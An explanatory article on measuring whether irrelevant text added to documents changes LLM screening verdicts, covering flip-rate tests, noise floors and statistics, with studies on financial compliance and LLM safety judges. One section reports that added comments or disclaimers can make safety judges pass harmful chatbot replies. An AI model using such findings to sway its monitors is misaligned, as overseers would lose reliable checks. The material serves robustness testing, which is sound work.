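# Robustness of LLM-based document screening to irrelevant text insertions

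## What is LLM document screening, and what counts as irrelevant text?

LLM document screening means using a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check a document against a rule. The document might be a securities prospectus, a loan application, an auditor's report or a company's written procedure. The model, called a screening model, receives the document's text and the rule, then returns a verdict, which is one label from a short fixed list such as "compliant" and "non-compliant".

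The main appeal of LLM screening is that it saves reading time. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, lends to banks only against collateral, and someone has to check that each security meets legal and financial criteria. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, report that there are thousands of new securities a year and that a prospectus can run to hundreds of pages, with the evidence scattered throughout.

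Most of the text in a screened document is irrelevant to any given rule. A trained examiner ignores this text, but a language model computes its answer from the whole input, so irrelevant text can in principle change the answer. Finding out how often this happens requires measurement.

A rule requires Marlow Pay, a fictional payment company, to report serious security incidents to its regulator within 15 days. Its incident-reporting plan promises to report them within 30, so the correct verdict is "non-compliant". Somebody then adds a paragraph about the staff canteen's opening hours and weekly menu, without changing the original text. The correct verdict is still "non-compliant" because the plan still promises 30 days. If the model answered "non-compliant" before the addition and "compliant" after it, either the canteen paragraph changed the answer or the model would have changed its answer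 anyway on a second reading of the original plan.

### From file to verdict

Screening starts with software that converts the file to plain text, using optical character recognition where the pages are images. Conversion can introduce errors. Hamotskyi and colleagues first worked with text that contained erratic spacing and stray characters, many left over from checkboxes. Their models produced repetitive and malformed output until the researchers cleaned the text and changed converter.

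The rules also need preparation. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to extract the requirements that a loan application can meet or fail from the 90 numbered paragraphs of the corporate lending policy at Erste Bank in Austria. Most paragraphs yielded none because they define terms or set out internal procedures. Each of the 36 rules in the final set became a structured record of what it requires, when it applies and which exceptions it allows.

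Developers must also choose how much of the document to give the model. The Erste Bank and Bundesbank prototypes put the whole text into the prompt. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, used retrieval instead, in a proof of concept at one of the Big Four professional services firms. Their software cuts a company's documents into short chunks and, for each compliance question, gives the model only the few chunks closest to it in meaning (four in the final version). One of their sample questions, whether a company's incident procedures assign staff roles and responsibilities for responding to incidents, is similar to the Marlow rule. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes a similar filter for banks' know-your-customer checks, which passes on only the most relevant pages. With retrieval, Marlow's canteen paragraph would probably never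 reach the model. An added paragraph about incidents might well reach it, and could even displace the chunk that contains the 30-day promise.

The prompt contains the rule, the text, and instructions on how to answer. For Marlow, it would contain the 15-day rule, the plan, the permitted labels, and a request to decide whether the plan satisfies the rule and to cite the evidence. Erste Bank's prototype checks each application against each rule separately, so 36 rules and 11 applications came to 396 checks.

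Screening systems use different sets of verdicts. Voboril uses five: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception (a recognised deviation that staff must document), missing information, and manual review required. The Bundesbank prototype classifies a prospectus as "eligible" or "ineligible" based on six criteria, including the currency and full repayment at maturity. Ordinary program code combines the six answers, and a prospectus is eligible only if it meets all the criteria. One mistaken "no" is therefore enough to reject a sound prospectus, while a prospectus with a single real defect is accepted only if the model errs on that criterion.

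Finally, a person reviews some of the results. In the know-your-customer pipeline, staff check every field the model extracts because regulation requires it. *NLP-based Decision Support System for Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2023) describes the Bundesbank's pre-LLM tool, which marked a document for human evaluation whenever it found no evidence on one of the simpler criteria. If staff open only the files the system flags, the model's output is in effect the final decision on all the others.

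### Who uses such systems, and for what

Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 financial authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Between January and March 2025, 32 of them were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI in supervision. Only 12 of the 32 were already using it, mostly for drafting, summarising and translating. Document review, where the model assesses a submission against the regulations, was still largely in experiments or development. Only one authority had an application that its staff needed to complete a supervisory process. The survey is almost two years old, so the counts are probably too low now.

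Two of the survey's cases come close to Marlow's situation. One authority receives long yearly compliance reports on payment companies, which outside auditors write in no consistent format. Its application extracts the text, uses an LLM to summarise it by topic and grade the level of compliance, and puts the results on a dashboard. Supervisors use the dashboard to choose companies for closer examination or enforcement. Another authority was developing a tool for recovery plans, in which large banks set out how they would restore their finances after severe stress. The tool checks whether the required elements are present, classifies them, gives reasons for the classifications and flags what needs a closer look, but supervisors make the final evaluation.

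The model makes no formal decision in either case, but its grade matters a good deal because it determines whose file a supervisor opens first, or opens at all. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) use the model only to rank possible differences between prospectuses and capital rules, which experts then judge. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was still considering AI-assisted case reviews in October 2026 and planned to leave difficult judgments to human specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Outside finance, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on descriptions of UK research projects and similarly concluded that the models could support an early assessment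 under human oversight.

Most tools for checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, don't read documents. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools. Eight are questionnaires about the user's AI system, two are chat assistants, and only three of the 12 accept documentation. The researchers rate the tools as fit for early orientation but warn that relying on them may foster a false sense of compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is closer to document screening. It gives models an article of the Act and an excerpt of technical documentation, and has them score compliance from 1 to 5.

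### Irrelevant to which rule?

Irrelevant text is text whose presence should not change the correct verdict under the rule in question. In symbols, let V(R, D) stand for the correct verdict on document D under rule R. A passage T is irrelevant if

V(R, D + T) = V(R, D),

where D + T is the same document with the passage added and its original words unchanged.

Whether text is irrelevant depends heavily on R. A sentence in the canteen paragraph saying that the kitchen leaves cooked rice out overnight would make no difference under the incident-reporting rule, but it may be the most important sentence in the file under a food-safety rule. Irrelevance also depends on D. A promise to report within 15 days would settle the question in a plan that names no deadline, but would add nothing to a plan that already promises to report within ten. V has to come from somebody who knows the rule, because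 if irrelevance meant "whatever the model ignores", every model would look perfectly robust.

Added text falls into four broad kinds, which differ in how easily a reader could mistake them for evidence.

| Kind of added text | Example in Marlow's plan | Why the plan still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | "The canteen serves hot lunches from noon until two." | Lunch has nothing to do with incidents. |
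| Boilerplate | "Marlow may revise this document from time to time." | The sentence would fit any company's plan and sets no deadline. |
| On-topic text without evidence | "A serious security incident can cost a payment company its customers' trust." | The subject is right, but the sentence gives no reporting time. |
| Claim-adding text | "Marlow's reporting procedures meet all regulatory requirements." | Saying so does not shorten the 30 days. |

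Boilerplate is standard wording that appears in many filings and gives little information about the particular filer. It can still be relevant to screening. For example, some issuers put their general terms in a base prospectus and publish a shorter prospectus for each security, and a security's eligibility can depend on those general terms. A tester who adds or removes such passages, assuming they are irrelevant, could change the correct verdict.

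On-topic text that contains no evidence is harder to distinguish from text that does. For example, Hamotskyi and colleagues note that a prospectus may mention several currencies, but only the one in which the issuer denominates the security counts towards eligibility. In the Erste Bank trial, one loan application ended with a list of covenants (contractual obligations on the borrower) from a previous loan. The model could not work out which loan they belonged to, and it failed to flag that the new loan had none. Voboril did not rerun the check without the list, so the list is only a plausible cause of the error.

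Claim-adding text asserts something that a reader could consider relevant to the verdict, so even people may disagree about whether it is irrelevant. In another Erste Bank application, the document itself stated that a policy exception applied. The model recognised the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application had disclosed it. This answer was wrong under the bank's labels, but not absurd, since the policy asks staff to document exceptions. The trial had 13 known policy exceptions and the model missed two, this one and the one with the old covenants. Two errors are a small sample, but both involved text on the same subject as the rule. With claim-adding text in particular, somebody has to decide the correct verdict on the longer document before counting a changed answer as an error.

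Text that gives the model instructions poses a different problem, prompt injection, in which the model treats part of the document as a command instead of material to assess. Irrelevant text contains no command, and it can end up in a filing without anyone intending to influence the verdict.

### Missed violations and false flags

A missed violation occurs when a screening model passes a document that breaks the rule, and a false flag occurs when it flags a document that satisfies the rule. If the canteen paragraph changes Marlow's verdict from "non-compliant" to "compliant", that is a missed violation. If Marlow had promised to report within ten days, "compliant" would be the correct verdict, and it would be a false flag if the same paragraph changed it to "non-compliant".

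These plain names are clearer than the statistical ones, which change meaning between studies. For Hamotskyi and colleagues, a "false negative" is a sound prospectus that the system rejects. In the compliance results of Roman and colleagues, where the aim is to find failures, it is a failure that the system misses.

A false flag goes to a reviewer, who can usually correct it by reading the document. This takes staff time and may lead to an unnecessary letter to the filer. A missed violation may never reach a reviewer. Marlow's plan is archived as compliant, and the mistake is discovered only when an incident happens and the regulator learns of it two weeks after the deadline.

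Developers of these systems accordingly tend to tolerate false flags. Voboril found that the Erste Bank prototype over-flagged and considered this preferable to overlooking violations. Of its 396 checks, 106 returned a result other than "compliant", which left staff roughly ten to look into per application, although several could concern the same problem. The Bundesbank prototype, running on two models from 2024 (Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R), rejected 18 to 20% of the eligible prospectuses. Even so, about one in ten of the prospectuses it accepted was ineligible, which is the more serious error.

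Roman and colleagues built the preference into the verdict. Their models often answered "no evidence" where the company had failed the requirement, so the final version counts every "no evidence" as "non-compliant". They reasoned that a company that complied would normally have documented it. With GPT-4, the best of the four models compared, the system caught 55% of non-compliant cases before the change and 85% after it, when 72% of its flags were correct. Part of the gain comes from relabelling, because the percentages are consistent only if cases whose true label was "no evidence" were also moved into the non-compliant class, so that confusing the two labels no longer counted as a mistake. Under this rule, irrelevant text that only hides the evidence will tend to cause a false flag, while causing a missed violation requires text that makes a non-compliant document look compliant.

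## How does a verdict-flip test work?

A verdict-flip test compares a screening model's verdicts on the same document with and without an irrelevant text insertion. One changed verdict proves little, because the model might also change its verdict on a second reading of the original. Testers therefore use many documents and have the model judge each original twice. They then check whether verdicts change more often after an insertion than between two readings of the original.

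### The procedure

1. Collect documents, and have people who know the rule decide the correct verdict on each.
2. Have the model judge every original document. These answers are the baseline verdicts.
3. Have the model judge every original again, to find out how often its verdict changes when the document does not.
4. Add the insertion to each document, leave all the original words in place, and confirm that the correct verdict is still the same.
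5. Have the model judge the longer documents.
6. Compare the verdicts document by document.

The collection should include both violating and compliant documents, because an insertion may hide violations without causing false flags, or the reverse. Everything except the document has to stay the same, including the model version, the wording of the rule and the settings. Testers usually set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. If the system uses retrieval, the test should start from the whole file, or it will miss cases where the added text displaces the chunk that contains the evidence.

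Confirming the correct verdict in step 4 takes human work. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) set a strict standard for a related task. It tested LLM judges, which are models that assess or compare texts, usually the output of other AI systems. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The study reworded only the policy, and kept a rewording only if three annotators all agreed that it preserved six features, such as the policy's scope and its exceptions. About 97% of the rewordings passed at the first attempt. A tester could certify insertions the same way, by asking several people who know the rule whether the added passage changes the verdict.

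The tester should also decide how to count unreadable answers before seeing the results. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges Weng and colleagues tested, returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons. The measured effect was 7.6% when these were left out and 26.6% when each was counted as a changed verdict. It makes sense to count unreadable answers separately, because a screening system would probably send them to a person.

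### Testing without an answer key

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that helps when testers don't know what a program's correct output should be, as is often the case. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) credits T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu with introducing the method in 1998. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for a number and its negative. If the results differ, the tester knows the program has a fault without having to work out the square.

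In general, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ stand in a certain relation, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must stand in another:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

In a verdict-flip test, x₂ is x₁ plus irrelevant text, and the model must give both the same verdict. This check needs no labels, so a regulator could run it on thousands of old filings that nobody has reviewed. Without labels, though, a flip shows only that one of the two verdicts is wrong. A change from "non-compliant" to "compliant" is a missed violation for Marlow but a corrected error for a company that is compliant. The check also misses cases where the model gives the same wrong verdict twice. Step 1 includes labels for these reasons.

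Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, studied the method on a very large scale. They searched 1,024 papers, catalogued 191 relations and implemented 36 of them, then ran about 560,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2). The tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related. None of these tasks is compliance screening, and even the longest texts averaged only about 180 words.

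On average, 18% of the tests failed, and failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%. The relation closest to an insertion test, adding a random sentence at the end, failed in 11% of cases.

The researchers inspected 937 of these failures by hand (967 according to the paper's results section) and judged about 62% to be real model errors. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. For instance, an automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms occurred because the software that compared free-text answers treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different.

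A verdict-flip test avoids some of these problems. Verdicts come from a fixed list, so software can compare them exactly, and an insertion leaves the original words unchanged. The added text may still be relevant to the rule, though, so flips can't be counted as model errors unless someone checks for this. Multiplying 18% by 62% also doesn't show that the models were at fault in 11% of tests, because Cho and colleagues inspected equal numbers of failures from every combination of model, task and relation. Rare kinds of failure therefore had as much weight in the 62% as common ones.

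Repeating a failed test does not solve this either. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. Counting the original run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times, so they concluded that randomness is not a major concern. That seems a little generous, since the other 38% failed in at most half of the runs. More importantly, rerunning a test repeats any bad edit in it. Among the failures they had inspected, those caused by a bad edit were the most repeatable, with 46% occurring in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures.

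Software can do some of the checking. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small classification models with edits that had to pass an automatic filter. The filter accepts an edit only if the original and edited versions appear to imply each other and the result still reads naturally. Human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted edits had kept the label. The filter suits paraphrases better than insertions, because insertions are meant to add information. Marlow's original plan implies nothing about the canteen's opening hours, so a strict version of the filter would reject the canteen paragraph.

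### From changed verdicts to rates

Write V for the correct verdict on a document, y for the baseline verdict and z for the verdict after the insertion. The flip rate is

F = (number of documents with y = V and z ≠ y) / (number of documents with y = V).

The condition y = V restricts the count to documents the model judged correctly at first, because a change from a wrong verdict to the right one does no damage. This condition makes a big difference in practice: in the study by Cho and colleagues, the original answer was already wrong in almost half of the failed tests.

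Each direction needs its own rate. With N for "non-compliant" and C for "compliant", they are

missed violations: (number with V = N, y = N, z = C) / (number with V = N, y = N)

false flags: (number with V = C, y = C, z = N) / (number with V = C, y = C).

A system with more verdicts, such as Erste Bank's with five, can flip in more directions, and some flips matter more than others. For example, after a change from "non-compliant" to "manual review required", a person still reviews the file.

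A flip rate that counts both directions together can hide a strong imbalance between them. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and broken punctuation to texts that four models judged for social bias. In the most extreme case, verdicts changed from neutral to biased 120 times as often as the reverse.

Overall accuracy hides even more verdict changes, because gains and losses cancel. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had models screen abstracts for literature reviews, either one at a time or in batches of 20. For Llama 3.3 70B on one review, batching raised the score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that puts most weight on not losing relevant studies, but 85 individual decisions became worse and only 29 became better.

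Many studies of LLM judges report two other rates, which go back to Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*. The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change to the text, and the consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the model simply judges the original again. With y′ for the repeated verdict and n for the number of documents,

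RR = (number with z = y) / n

CR = (number with y′ = y) / n.

On the same set of documents, 1 − RR is the share of verdicts that change after the insertion, and 1 − CR is the share that change when the same input is repeated. Neither rate depends on whether the verdicts are correct.

It also helps to know how many changes there would be if the second verdict had nothing to do with the first. Suppose the model flags a share p of the documents before the insertion and a share q after it. If the two verdicts were independent, they would differ on a share

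p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

of the documents. This comes to 50% if the model flags half of the documents each time. If it flags 98% each time, it comes to only 3.9%. So a model that flagged 98% of its documents at random, without reading any of them, would change fewer than one verdict in 25. A low rate of change is weak evidence of careful reading when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

### The noise floor

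Language models can give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed. Between runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Earlier work attributes such changes to tiny rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together, but Ayyagari did not test the cause. The true rates may be higher, because a model looks more consistent than it is if the server reuses stored answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used only 29 questions, two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on average.

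These models were choosing the better of two answers, which is often harder than deciding whether 30 days exceeds 15, so the rates may not apply to compliance screening. The rates also vary so much between models that a tester has to measure the noise floor for each system.

Comparing a model with its own baseline verdicts removes only steady differences between models, such as a general tendency to call texts biased. It does not remove random changes in verdicts, although Ryu and colleagues suggest that it does. If a model changes 2% of its verdicts at random, about 2% will change after any insertion, even one that has no effect.

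The usual correction is to subtract the repeat rate from the flip rate. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, the reworded policies changed similar shares of verdicts for the two models, about 7.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. On plain repeats, GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of verdicts and Gemini only 1.1%. After subtraction, the effect of the rewording was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, too small to distinguish from zero, and 7.6 points for Gemini.

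Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call the difference the excess:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

Unlike ordinary LLM judges, which write text, typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer. The typical decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by the robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess. Most of its apparent advantage came from changing fewer verdicts at random.

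Subtraction slightly understates the effect of an insertion. Suppose the insertion on its own would change a share c of the verdicts and chance changes a share r. With two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice is back where it started. If the two causes act independently, the share of changed verdicts is

c(1 − r) + r(1 − c),

and subtracting r leaves c(1 − 2r). Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that changes 10% of its verdicts by chance and a cue that changes 20%. The tester sees 26% change, subtracts 10, and gets 16 instead of 20. For a consistent model the gap is negligible.

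A second kind of noise floor uses neutral text of the same length instead of a plain repeat. Lukassen and colleagues had judges compare answers from AI assistants and added a note about one assistant's identity, for example that it "identifies as Black". The control was a note that the assistant identifies as a software engineer. The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the control did, so their small effect came from adding any note. To find out whether a boilerplate paragraph changes more verdicts than any other paragraph of its length, a tester should compare it with neutral text. But if the question is whether irrelevant text changes verdicts at all, the flips caused by neutral text are part of the effect being measured, so the plain repeat is the right floor.

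The number of runs matters too. Suppose that on a given document the model returns its less usual verdict with probability q. Two runs disagree if one gives the usual verdict and the other does not, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Three runs disagree unless all three verdicts are the same, which has probability

1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q).

So three runs will show disagreement one and a half times as often as two, even though the model is the same. A flip rate compares two verdicts, one before and one after the insertion. If the tester compares it with the share of documents on which three repeats were not unanimous, the floor will be too high and a real effect may go unnoticed. The tester can avoid this by comparing the three runs in pairs and averaging the results, as Weng and colleagues did. The gap is larger with ten runs. In a pilot with 50 questions, Ayyagari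 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one deviating verdict on 20% of them, although any two runs differed on only 6.4%.

### A worked example

A regulator has 400 filings that all violate a rule. The screening model flags 380 of them and misses 20. The regulator adds the same irrelevant paragraph to every filing and runs the model again. This time, the model misses 15 of the filings it had flagged and flags 4 it had missed.

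| | Flagged after insertion | Passed after insertion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at baseline | 365 | 15 | 380 |
| Passed at baseline | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 369 | 31 | 400 |

The flip rate is 15/380, or 3.9%. All 15 flips are missed violations, because every filing in the set breaks the rule. When the regulator reruns the 380 flagged filings without the paragraph, 6 pass, so the repeat rate is 6/380, or 1.6%, and the excess is 2.4 percentage points. Across all 400 filings, 19 verdicts (4.8%) changed. Independent verdicts would have differed on about 12% of filings.

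The number of missed violations has risen from 20 to 31. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the regulator can use the exact McNemar test, which considers only the filings whose verdict changed. If the paragraph has no effect, each of the 19 changes is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 is

2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + C(19,2) + C(19,3) + C(19,4)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 5,036 / 524,288 ≈ 0.019,

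where C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k changes out of 19. A result this uneven would occur by chance about once in 50 tests, so the paragraph probably does make the model miss more violations.

If the inserted paragraph has no effect, the numbers of flips in the two directions should be about equal, even though the model started with 380 correct verdicts and only 20 wrong ones. Suppose the model flags a particular filing with probability p each time, with or without the paragraph. Then "flagged, then passed" and "passed, then flagged" both have probability p(1 − p). This holds for every filing, so the expected totals are equal too.

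The McNemar test detects only a net shift in one direction. If 15 filings had changed from flagged to passed and another 15 from passed to flagged, it would detect no shift, although the paragraph might have changed 30 verdicts. The regulator should therefore also compare the insertion with the plain repeat, filing by filing. The result depends on how many of the 6 filings that passed on the repeat are among the 15 that passed after the insertion. If all 6 are, 9 filings passed only with the paragraph and none passed only on the repeat, and the same kind of test gives p = 0.004. If none are, the split is 15 to 6 and p = 0.08. The totals don't show this overlap, so the tester has to keep each filing's verdict from every run.

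### Confidence intervals and many insertions

A flip rate from 380 filings is an estimate. One standard confidence interval for a proportion f out of n is the Wilson interval,

[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence (and no longer a verdict). For 15 out of 380 it runs from 2.4 to 6.4%, and for the 6 changes on the repeat from 0.7 to 3.4%. The two intervals overlap, but this does not mean that the rates are the same, since both come from the same filings and a paired comparison is more sensitive.

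For more complicated quantities, testers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of documents at random from the original set, with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Each time they draw a document, they have to include all its verdicts, because the verdicts on ten insertions in one filing are not independent.

Testing many insertions also makes false discoveries more likely. If a tester tries 20 harmless paragraphs and accepts any result with p below 0.05, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 insertions the threshold would be 0.0025, so the regulator's p-value of 0.019 would no longer count as significant.

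Lukassen and colleagues use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted results. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k. The regulator's result would pass if at least seven of the other 19 insertions had p-values at least as small. Neither correction adjusts the flip rate. The worst of 20 insertions will usually look worse than it is, because the tester picked it for its high flip rate, so it needs a second test on new documents.

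A real effect may also be too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole confidence interval for the excess lies above five percentage points. The regulator's excess of 2.4 points would not meet this threshold, but five points seems lenient for missed violations. At 2.4 points, an insertion would cause the model to miss about 240 of every 10,000 violating filings that it would otherwise have flagged.

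If no verdict changes, the test can still put an upper limit on the flip rate. Suppose the model had correctly flagged 300 filings and still flagged every one after the insertion. With a true flip rate of f, the probability of seeing no flips is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 1%. For n documents with no flips, the upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents. The limit applies only to the insertion tested and to documents like those in the sample.

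The documents also have to be independent. Hida and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt stating what share of the studies was relevant. When Llama 3.3 70B judged abstracts in batches of 20, none of its 6,642 decisions changed. The rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 0.05%, but decisions within a batch may depend on one another. Counting the roughly 330 batches instead of the abstracts raises the limit to about 0.9%.

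### The Judge Reliability Harness

Testers can do some of this with existing software. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that produces test suites for LLM judges. The user supplies texts and the judge's instructions. A language model writes altered versions of each text, which people can accept, edit or reject. The software then runs the judge and reports how often it gave the expected verdict.

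Some of the tests change only the layout, for example by adding blank lines or indentation. Others paraphrase, shorten, or lengthen the text without changing the facts. The suite also includes identical copies, used to measure the noise floor, and versions rewritten so that the verdict should change. None of these is quite an insertion test. The lengthened version comes closest, but the model rewrites the text instead of leaving the original words in place.

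The developers tried the suite on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (replaced by Opus 4.5 for one benchmark), Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No judge was reliable throughout, and on most benchmarks layout changes reduced reliability more than paraphrases did. However, the samples were very small, with ten texts per test on three benchmarks and 16 on the fourth. A judge that passed all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%. On one test of altered records of AI agents' actions, Opus 4.5 scored 69% and the other three judges scored 88%, a difference of three records.

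The suite's scoring also differs from a flip rate because it compares each verdict with the expected one instead of the judge's own baseline. A text that the judge would have got wrong anyway therefore counts as a robustness failure. A screening team could fix this by also running the original texts and keeping only those the model judges correctly. The human review is worth keeping because, although the reviewers changed none of the short texts, they had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records into which the software had introduced violations.

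## How often do short insertions change the verdict, and which ones do it?

A short insertion that makes no claim usually changes few verdicts. In a direct test from September 2026, such text flipped about 2% of correct verdicts for the two most sensitive LLM judges and at most 0.6% for the others. In other experiments, however, a few paragraphs of unrelated text reduced a model's correct answers by a third, and a short story moved the probability of an answer by 30 percentage points. Differences in the models, the tasks and the content of the added text explain much of this gap. All of this evidence comes from related tasks, mostly deciding whether a text is safe or which of two answers is better, so the rates may not apply to compliance screening.

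### Comments that make no claim

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a test very close to a verdict-flip test. They took 600 chatbot replies to harmful requests, half of which complied and half of which refused. Eight judges, one keyword matcher and seven LLMs at temperature zero, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers then added one of nine fixed texts before or after each reply and confirmed by computer that the reply itself was byte-for-byte identical. Five of the nine texts were pure commentary, such as a disclaimer or a moral remark.

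As in compliance screening, the judge applies a written rule to a text and picks a label. The table shows how often the five comments flipped a correct verdict. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are guard models, which companies use to filter chatbot inputs and outputs.

| Judge | Flip rate, all five comments | Flip rate, most effective comment | Noise floor (three runs not unanimous) |
|---|---|---|---|
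| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | at most 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | at most 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | at most 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | at most 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | at most 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The noise floors are not directly comparable with the flip rates, because three runs disagree more often than two and a flip counts only changes from right to wrong. For a judge that is nearly always right, chance alone should produce a flip rate of about a third of the floor. That chance rate is less than 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini, so most of its 2.1% flip rate is a real effect. It is 1.6% for DeepSeek-Chat, so chance could explain all its flips on these comments. Llama Guard 4's floor is less certain because the researchers could measure it only on replies with added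 text.

GPT-4o-mini's worst result, 4.8% (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.9%), comes from 14 flips among 291 correct verdicts. The same comment corrected five wrong verdicts, and the 14-to-5 split is not quite significant on the McNemar test (p = 0.064). But when GPT-4o-mini reread those replies without the comment, its verdicts did not vary, and this comparison is significant even after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.001). The comment clearly changed individual verdicts, but its net effect on the number of missed harmful replies is less certain.

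The comment also made the judge less consistent. Three readings of the same reply disagreed 3.3% of the time with the comment and 0.5% without it. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the flip rate only from 4.8% to 4.5%.

Some comments made judges stricter. With a disclaimer added, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies it had previously passed and missed no new ones. Llama Guard 4 did the same for 16 replies when a moral remark was added at the end. These corrections don't appear in the flip rate, which counts only verdicts that were correct at first. But a judge that becomes stricter for no good reason may also flag harmless texts. Claude's highest flip rate in the table, 1.8%, came from such errors, after the researchers added a lecture to replies that had refused the request.

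Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, used a different kind of irrelevant text. They had 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety models, decide whether users' requests were safe. Many requests contained regional expressions or recent slang and came with a short explanation of the term. The researchers then shuffled the explanations, so that a request might come with an explanation of a term it did not contain.

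The shuffled explanations caused no notable drop in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, on either the 194 English requests or the 779 in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Some individual verdicts did change, but F1 can stay level when verdicts change in both directions. Across relevant and irrelevant explanations, the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the multilingual requests. Some of the changes were probably random, since the study's measure of change does not subtract a repeat rate. Changes were about twice as common on the English set, which the researchers had written around terms the models were unlikely to know.

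The judges that changed their verdicts most often after a relevant explanation also tended to change them most often after an irrelevant one. Relevant explanations raised the average F1 on the English set by 0.06, so some of this sensitivity was useful.

### The food note

A benchmark by Ye and colleagues includes a deliberately silly insertion saying that one of two AI assistants loves pasta and enjoys foreign desserts. Other researchers have reused it, so old and new models can be compared on the same text. The models must choose the better of two answers, so the task is less like compliance screening than the safety tests are.

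Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, attached the note to whichever answer the judge had just rejected and asked it to judge again. Their judges included two small older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. With the note, Qwen's agreement with human preferences fell by two to eight percentage points on five of six question types. Mistral's fell on three types and rose on the other three.

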